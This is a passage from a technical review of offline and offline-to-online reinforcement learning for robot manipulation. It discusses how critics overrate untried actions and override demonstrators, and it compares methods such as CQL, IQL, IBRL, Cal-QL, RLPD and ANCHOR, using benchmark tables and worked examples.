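| AntMaze, large | 111 | 64 | 0.2 | 65.2 |

Value errors fell by 87% to 95% on HalfCheetah, where scores barely changed, and by 28% to 42% on AntMaze, where scores improved greatly. This fits the earlier point that an error does harm only if it differs between the actions being compared. Zhang and colleagues measured value errors but not rankings, so their results support the claim that safer actions make better targets more directly than the claim that wrongful overrides fall on untried actions.

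Like TD3's minimum, the method offers little protection where both critics overrate the same grip.

### What caution costs

A learner can also wrongly override its demonstrators in favor of a tried action. This happened 3% of the time in the eleven-action example, and it would happen more often if the data contained only one or two recordings of each tried action. Neither CQL nor IQL is designed to detect a recorded action that is rated highly because of one lucky outcome.

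The greater drawback is that penalizing untried actions also blocks real improvements, which are often untried as well. Suppose the learner in the example subtracts 4 points from the rating of every untried action. The chance that a single untried action worth 9 outranks the demonstrated one falls from 31% to 0.8%, but the chance for an untried action truly worth 12 also falls, from 83% to 17%.

In the theory behind Oh and Lee's method, as the noise shrinks to zero, the best policy under their altered targets chooses only recorded actions. An untried grip gets the average value of its nearest recorded neighbours minus a distance penalty, so it can never outrank all of them, even if it is much better.

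CQL can also discourage good recorded actions if they are rare. If a policy always takes one action in a state, and that action makes up a share p of the state's data, tabular CQL lowers the state's value by α(1/p − 1) at each update, which is α when p is one half and 9α when p is one tenth. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. Fewer expert examples would hurt many learners, so CQL's penalty may not account for the whole decline.

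### When the critic is not the bottleneck

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) challenged the assumption that a bad critic is usually the main limit on an offline learner's performance. They combined three ways of training a critic with three ways of deriving a policy from it, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

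How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the critic was trained. An actor trained to maximize the critic's ratings, with a cloning loss to keep it near the data, did at least as well as IQL's weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with varied exploratory data, switching from weighted cloning to this actor raised the score from 99 to 191 with the same critic. Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, and a few highly rated examples can dominate its training. The choice of critic mattered more only on the large AntMaze task, where the critic has to learn from rare rewards and long, poor attempts.

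Unfamiliar states were the other common obstacle. Park and colleagues let offline learners continue training live on six tasks and tracked how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks the distance shrank in the states the learner itself visited but not in the recorded ones. The learners had apparently already learned about as much as they could from the recorded states. Data from a noisier expert covered more states and generally gave better results than cleaner data.

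They also found that scores improved on many tasks when they nudged each of IQL's chosen actions at test time in the direction that raised the critic's estimate. This seems to conflict with the argument about untried actions, because such nudges should lead towards overrated actions. But the nudges were limited, and they started from a policy that training had kept close to the data, where the critic's gradient is more likely to be right.

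The study tested only learners that already had protection against wrongful overrides, so its results don't suggest that a learner could do without it. All three kinds of critic trained without evaluating untried actions, and all three ways of deriving a policy kept it near the data, both to avoid exploiting the critic's errors. Park and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the policy and the data can cause catastrophic overestimation if the method does nothing about it. Oh and Lee's rates for IQL show how poorly a critic trained without evaluating untried actions can still rank arbitrary actions.

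The finding about unfamiliar states narrows the argument. In a state that no recording reached, every action is untried, including the one that a cloned policy proposes on the demonstrator's behalf. Hu and colleagues' robot compares two untried actions, the cloned one and the learner's, whenever it leaves the recorded states. The critic's rating of the cloned action is then no better informed than its rating of the learner's, and it may underrate the first as easily as it overrates the second. The learner's action still has an unfair advantage, because the actor chose it for its high rating.

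## Whether trying the action corrects the critic: live training, 2020 to 2026

Live training lets a learner test the actions its critic overrates. If a robot arm tries an overrated grip and drops the block, training on the failure lowers the rating. Choosing highly rated actions leads the learner to wrongly override its demonstrators, but in live training it also reveals those mistakes.

Live training can correct the critic only if the robot carries out the overrated action, and it may never execute an override that occurs inside the imitation loss or the training target. The reward also has to reflect the outcome, but it may ignore damage such as scratches or, as Luo and colleagues pointed out, credit the robot for an attempt that a person rescued. Learning from failure is acceptable when the robot drops a foam block and loses a few seconds, but not when a wrong dose could kill a patient.

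### What each correction costs

The learner has to make at least one real mistake for each correction. In the previous section's example, the demonstrated action was worth 10 and each of five untried alternatives was worth 9, but the critic had a 31% chance of rating any given alternative above the demonstrated action. Suppose a single trial corrects a rating completely. The learner then tries every alternative initially rated above the demonstrated action, about 1.6 on average, before it settles on the demonstrator's choice. With a hundred untried alternatives, it would make about 31 mistakes.

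If the critic's errors in different states are independent, the learner has to repeat this trial and error in each state. With five untried alternatives per state, a 50-step task would take nearly 80 mistakes. A neural network can need fewer, because one failure may also lower the ratings of similar grips in similar states.

However, one trial is often too few to correct the critic. A loose grip may hold for ten steps before the block falls, and a Bellman target covers only one step. The critic must first learn that the last step was bad, then the one before it, until the lower value reaches the grip. The replay buffer helps because the learner can train on one failure many times without repeating it.

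Trying an action also does little to correct the critic's rating of the alternative. In the last row of the first section's table, the critic correctly rates the learner's grip at −31 but underrates the demonstrator's at −32, when it is worth −28. If the arm tries its own grip, it gets the −31 that the critic predicted, so the wrongful override continues. The critic can still learn from the demonstration in a recorded state, but in a new state the learner may never try the demonstrator's action unless it sometimes picks the lower-rated proposal, as Hu and colleagues' randomised choice allows.

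### Choosing between two proposals

The method of Hu and colleagues, imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), gives experience a good chance to correct the critic, because the robot carries out the overrides. The critic chooses between the cloned action a_IL and the actor's action a_RL both when the robot acts and in the training target,

y = r + γ max[Q̂′(s′,a_IL), Q̂′(s′,a_RL)],

where Q̂′ is the target network. The cloned action can raise a target that is too low, but it can't lower one that is too high.

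On four fairly simple simulated tasks with three scripted demonstrations each, IBRL learned within 40,000 steps, but so did a method that first cloned the demonstrations and then fine-tuned with an imitation loss. The difference was larger on Square, a task in which an arm fits a nut onto a peg. With 50 human demonstrations and camera images as input, IBRL solved it within 500,000 steps, while the other methods stayed below 60% success.

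A real robot trained with IBRL hung a cloth on a hook in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 65% for the cloned policy and 35% for the next-best reinforcement learning method. In a block-lifting test, Hu and colleagues placed the block at the edge of the camera's view, where no demonstration had started. The cloned policy never succeeded, while IBRL succeeded 95% of the time, so many of its overrides of the cloned policy must have been right. The success rates don't show how many other overrides were wrong, or how many times the robot had to fail before it corrected them.

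Learning slowed more when Hu and colleagues removed the cloned action from the training target than when they removed it from the robot's choice of action. This suggests that the cloned action helped more by improving the targets than by improving exploration.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) extended IBRL to teams of simulated robots. The critics score every combination of cloned and learned actions, so one robot can follow its cloned policy while another overrides it. In a task where three robots push a package, the cloned policies were often right for one robot and wrong for another. The team earned 21.3 when it could mix cloned and learned actions. When all three robots had to imitate or override together, it earned only 15.3, about the same as with the cloned policies alone.

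They also added a soft version of the Q-filter, in which each actor's imitation of its cloned policy strengthens smoothly as the critics favour the cloned actions more. Without this term, two robots carrying a ball through a narrow corridor did much worse when their actors worked alone (−111.6) than when the critics chose between proposals (−81.6). The critics kept choosing the cloned actions, but training didn't move the actors towards those actions. With the term, the robots scored about −69 both ways.

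A person then gave demonstrations for the corridor task by driving one robot at a time with a gamepad, and only 13 of the 24 episodes reached the goal. The actors outperformed the policy cloned from these demonstrations after about 123,000 steps, while two other methods using the same demonstrations needed nearly 300,000. The actors' final score was −87.7, against −143.4 for the cloned policy. Overriding an unreliable demonstrator improved performance here, but this was in a simulator, where collisions did no damage.

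### When the critic underrates the cloned action

*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Sloth, 2025) argues that IBRL's comparison between the cloned action and the actor's proposal can fail in unfamiliar states. Exploration noise takes the robot into such states, where the critic may overrate the actor's proposal and rank it above the cloned action. Shen and Sloth acknowledge that trying the proposal would reveal the overestimate, but they want to avoid exploring bad actions.

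Their remedy changes the states in which the critic rates the cloned policy. The learner uses the cloned action when

mean Q̂′(s_D,μ(s_D)) > mean Q̂′(s,π(s)),

where μ is the cloned policy, the states s_D come from the demonstrations, and the states s come from the replay buffer. The critic has relevant data for the left-hand side, so its estimate should be more reliable.

But this rule no longer compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the demonstrations mostly pass through promising states worth about −20, while the learner's own experience contains poor states worth about −35. The rule then selects the cloned action even in a state where the actor's action is better. In effect, the robot keeps imitating until the learner's average rating reaches that of the demonstrations. Shen and Sloth warn that a cloned policy that can't recover from unfamiliar states might keep repeating the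 same bad behaviour. They suggest comparing nearby states instead, though for simplicity they sampled the demonstration states at random.

They tested the rule on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and filling a wheel loader's bucket. The table shows average rewards with two learning algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

| Task and reward | TD3, IBRL's comparison | TD3, new comparison | SAC, IBRL's comparison | SAC, new comparison |
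|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, frequent reward | 1,055 | 2,735 | 2,747 | 3,455 |
| Drawer, sparse reward | 683 | 2,475 | 2,150 | 3,053 |
| Bucket, sparse reward | 71.7 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 81.8 |

With TD3 and sparse reward, the new comparison more than tripled the drawer score. Imitation loss also fell by about 80%, which Shen and Sloth take as evidence of less bootstrapping error. However, they measured this loss against actions in the replay buffer, so the drop shows that the actor stayed closer to the robot's past actions, which weren't always what the demonstrator would have done.

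Replacing TD3 with SAC, without changing the comparison, raised the same score to 2,150. Faulty comparisons may therefore explain only part of IBRL's difficulty. In bucket loading, where an action has three numbers instead of the drawer task's nine, IBRL was already close to the best score and the new rule made little difference.

The evidence for wrongful overrides is indirect because Shen and Sloth inferred them from ratings, imitation loss and rewards, and did not count the states where the critic preferred a worse action. They also used only two random seeds per method.

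The bucket-loading policy was trained in simulation and then completed all 25 loadings on a real wheel loader. Mistakes in simulation do little harm, but they correct the critic only for the simulated world. The bucket was on average 94% full of sand in simulation and 86% full on the real machine.

### How much does noise in the comparison explain?

If noisy ratings cause the Q-filter's mistakes, averaging several critics should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten critics. They also tried two rules that adjust how strongly the learner imitates based on how much the critics disagree.

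The first rule estimates the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p = Φ([mean Q̂(s,a_D) − mean Q̂(s,π(s))] / √(σ_D² + σ_L²)),

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability under a normal distribution, and σ_D and σ_L are the spreads of the critics' ratings for the demonstrated and learned actions. If the means are −27 and −26 and both spreads are 2, p is 0.36. The Q-filter would ignore this demonstration, but the probability rule imitates it at 36% strength.

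The second rule bases the imitation weight on the demonstrated action's lead A, the difference between the two means. The weight is exp(A/β) − 1, limited to the range 0 to 1, where β grows with the spread of the ratings. The table shows success rates over five runs, after 10 million steps for stacking and 1 million for the other tasks.

| Task | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Q-filter, ten critics | Probability weight | Lead-based weight |
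|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Pick and place | 0.080 | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.832 | 0.888 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.248 | 0.384 |

Averaging ten critics tripled the success rate at stacking two blocks, but only to 0.144, and gave no gain with three. Independent noise in the comparison therefore seems to explain little of the filter's failure at stacking. Averaging can't remove errors that all ten critics share, so those may still contribute.

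The much larger gains from weighting don't seem to come from fewer wrongful overrides. The lead-based rule succeeded 92% of the time on two blocks, against 14% for the ten-critic filter. This advantage can't come directly from keeping good demonstrations that the filter rejects, because the rule gives a demonstration zero weight whenever the mean rating favours the learner's action, which is exactly when the filter rejects the demonstration. Given the same critics and actor, the two methods would reject the same demonstrations, and the lead-based rule would imitate the rest no more strongly.

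A more likely explanation is that the actor learns better when imitation changes gradually. Zhu and colleagues argue that their weights make the actor's gradients less variable than the filter's on-off decisions do. If a steadier actor also collects better data and so improves the critics, critic error would still play an indirect part. Although the probability rule partly imitates demonstrations that the filter rejects, every stacking demonstration succeeded, so the extra imitation could have helped even if the critics had made no unusual errors.

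### Limiting the critic's guesses

Another approach lets the learner try new actions but limits the values the critic can assign to them. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD), which has no imitation loss. RLPD draws half of every training batch from earlier data and half from the learner's own experience, and it uses layer normalisation in the critic to limit these values.

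Layer normalisation holds the signals in the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed overall size. The rating is a weighted sum of those signals, so

|Q̂(s,a)| ≤ c‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of final weights and c is a constant that depends on the layer's width. The limit applies to every action, tried or not. An untried grip can no longer get an extreme rating merely because it lies far from the data.

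Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three simulated robot-hand tasks (spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball) with 22 human demonstrations. It outperformed earlier methods that had used more data. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the tasks, so trying actions and learning from the results was not enough on its own to correct the critic.

The critic can still rate an untried grip above a better one that was demonstrated, as long as both ratings stay within the bound. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, RLPD succeeded 97% of the time at pushing a block but only 6% of the time at stacking two blocks.

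### When experience makes the ranking worse

Many researchers train a learner offline first and then move it to live training. Early work treated this transition mainly as a data problem. *AWAC* (2020) constrained the actor to avoid errors from untried actions before live training, and *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) identified the shift in states and actions as the main obstacle. Later studies examined more closely why a good policy often collapses as soon as live training begins.

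*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced one such collapse to conservative Q-learning, which can rate even good actions far too low. Suppose the demonstrator's grip is worth −28 but the conservative critic rates it at −45. The arm tries a worse grip, truly worth −33, and the critic learns its value correctly. The learner then wrongly switches to the worse grip, which leads by 12 points because experience has corrected only its rating.

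In a simulated pick-and-place task, the success rate of conservative Q-learning fell when live training began, and recovered as its ratings rose to a realistic scale. Nakamoto and colleagues' *Cal-QL* stops lowering a rating once it falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. If that policy's value in the example is −30, the penalty won't push the rating of the learner's good grip below −30, so a grip worth −33 shouldn't be rated higher. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

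The collapse is worse if the learner discards its original data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated kitchen task in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. Conservative Q-learning and IQL fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL also fell, and although it recovered, it struggled to improve beyond its starting level. The critics fitted the new experience well, but their errors on the old data grew. A critic can therefore learn from the robot's mistakes while its value estimates for the demonstrator's actions get worse.

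Zhou and colleagues also found a "downward spiral" in the values. The first live targets use the critic's ratings for unfamiliar actions, which conservative training has made very low. Those low ratings reduce the values of the actions the robot has just taken. To remedy this, they collect 5,000 steps with the offline policy before updating anything, then use ordinary online learning with ten critics and layer normalisation.

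Keeping the old data prevents much of the early damage, but Zhou and colleagues found that continuing to train on it with an offline method slowed later improvement.

Some learners recover quickly. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median recovery time over 24 runs was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000. A robot that acts ten times a second would take 20 minutes to recover in the median case and just over an hour in the slowest. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period. Recovery can also take much longer. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) extended IQL's fine-tuning on the Hopper robot to a million steps. Performance dropped sharply at first and later rose above its starting level.

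### Keeping the cloned policy while the critic learns

If correcting the critic takes many mistakes, the learner can stay close to a competent policy in the meantime. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) did this in *XQCfD*, using human and other expert demonstrations. They observe that a randomly initialised critic rarely rates a cloned policy as the best one, so the actor soon abandons it. Nair and colleagues had seen the same thing when they cloned their demonstrations before reinforcement learning. On simulated robot-hand tasks where cloning already worked well, the methods compared with XQCfD needed between 100,000 and 1 million steps to regain the cloned policy's performance.

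XQCfD first trains the actor and the critic on the demonstrations. It then penalises the actor for moving away from the cloned policy, measured by KL divergence. The cloned policy's network is designed to spread its choices almost evenly over all actions in unfamiliar states, so the penalty there encourages the actor to explore instead of imitating an arbitrary guess.

Across 11 manipulation tasks, this learner showed little or no initial drop. On six of them, without the penalty, it lost the cloned behaviour completely and failed to learn. On the other five, the cloned policy was weak, and the penalty wasn't needed. A weaker penalty caused a larger early drop but allowed more improvement later.

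In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether repairing the critic would be enough to prevent the collapse. They discarded the offline data and tried several existing remedies, including Cal-QL, more critic updates per step, and Zhou and colleagues' warm-up. None reliably prevented an early collapse across tasks. They then penalised the critic for departing from its offline ratings, which slowed the change in ratings, but the policy still collapsed. Measures based on the critic's values didn't reliably predict which runs would fail.

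These results weaken the case that the critic is the only cause, though Cho and colleagues don't rule out that it contributes. Keeping the ratings fixed also preserves any wrong rankings they already contain.

Their own method keeps a small conservative penalty on the critic and holds the actor near the offline policy π_off. Ideally, the actor then chooses each action with probability proportional to

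π_off(a|s) exp(Q̂(s,a)/β),

where β sets the strength of the constraint and falls steadily to zero. Suppose the offline policy is 99 times as likely to choose a good grip as a bad one, but the critic wrongly rates the bad grip 2 points higher. With only these two grips available, the actor chooses the bad one 7% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.2. The constraint therefore gives the critic time to improve, but it won't prevent the wrongful override if the error is still there when β gets small.

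On six simulated tasks, this method greatly reduced the early collapse and had the best average final success rate. It helped most when the offline policy already did something useful.

An actor can also lose good behaviour when the critic is not the cause. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) studied learners that keep a cloned policy and continue to train it during practice. Once the original data is gone, the policy learns to copy the robot's own recent actions, including its mistakes, and loses the original behaviour. The robot's actions also become less varied, which gives the critic less useful experience to learn from. Freezing the cloned policy substantially improved three methods.

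It is also unclear whether the learner should keep its offline critic for live training. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the pretrained actor but starts with a new critic, on the argument that a new critic is inaccurate but has no systematic bias from long offline training. An untrained critic could damage the actor, so the method first trains the critic briefly on the offline data. That data contains no outcomes for untried actions, so the learner still has to discover those by trying the actions live.
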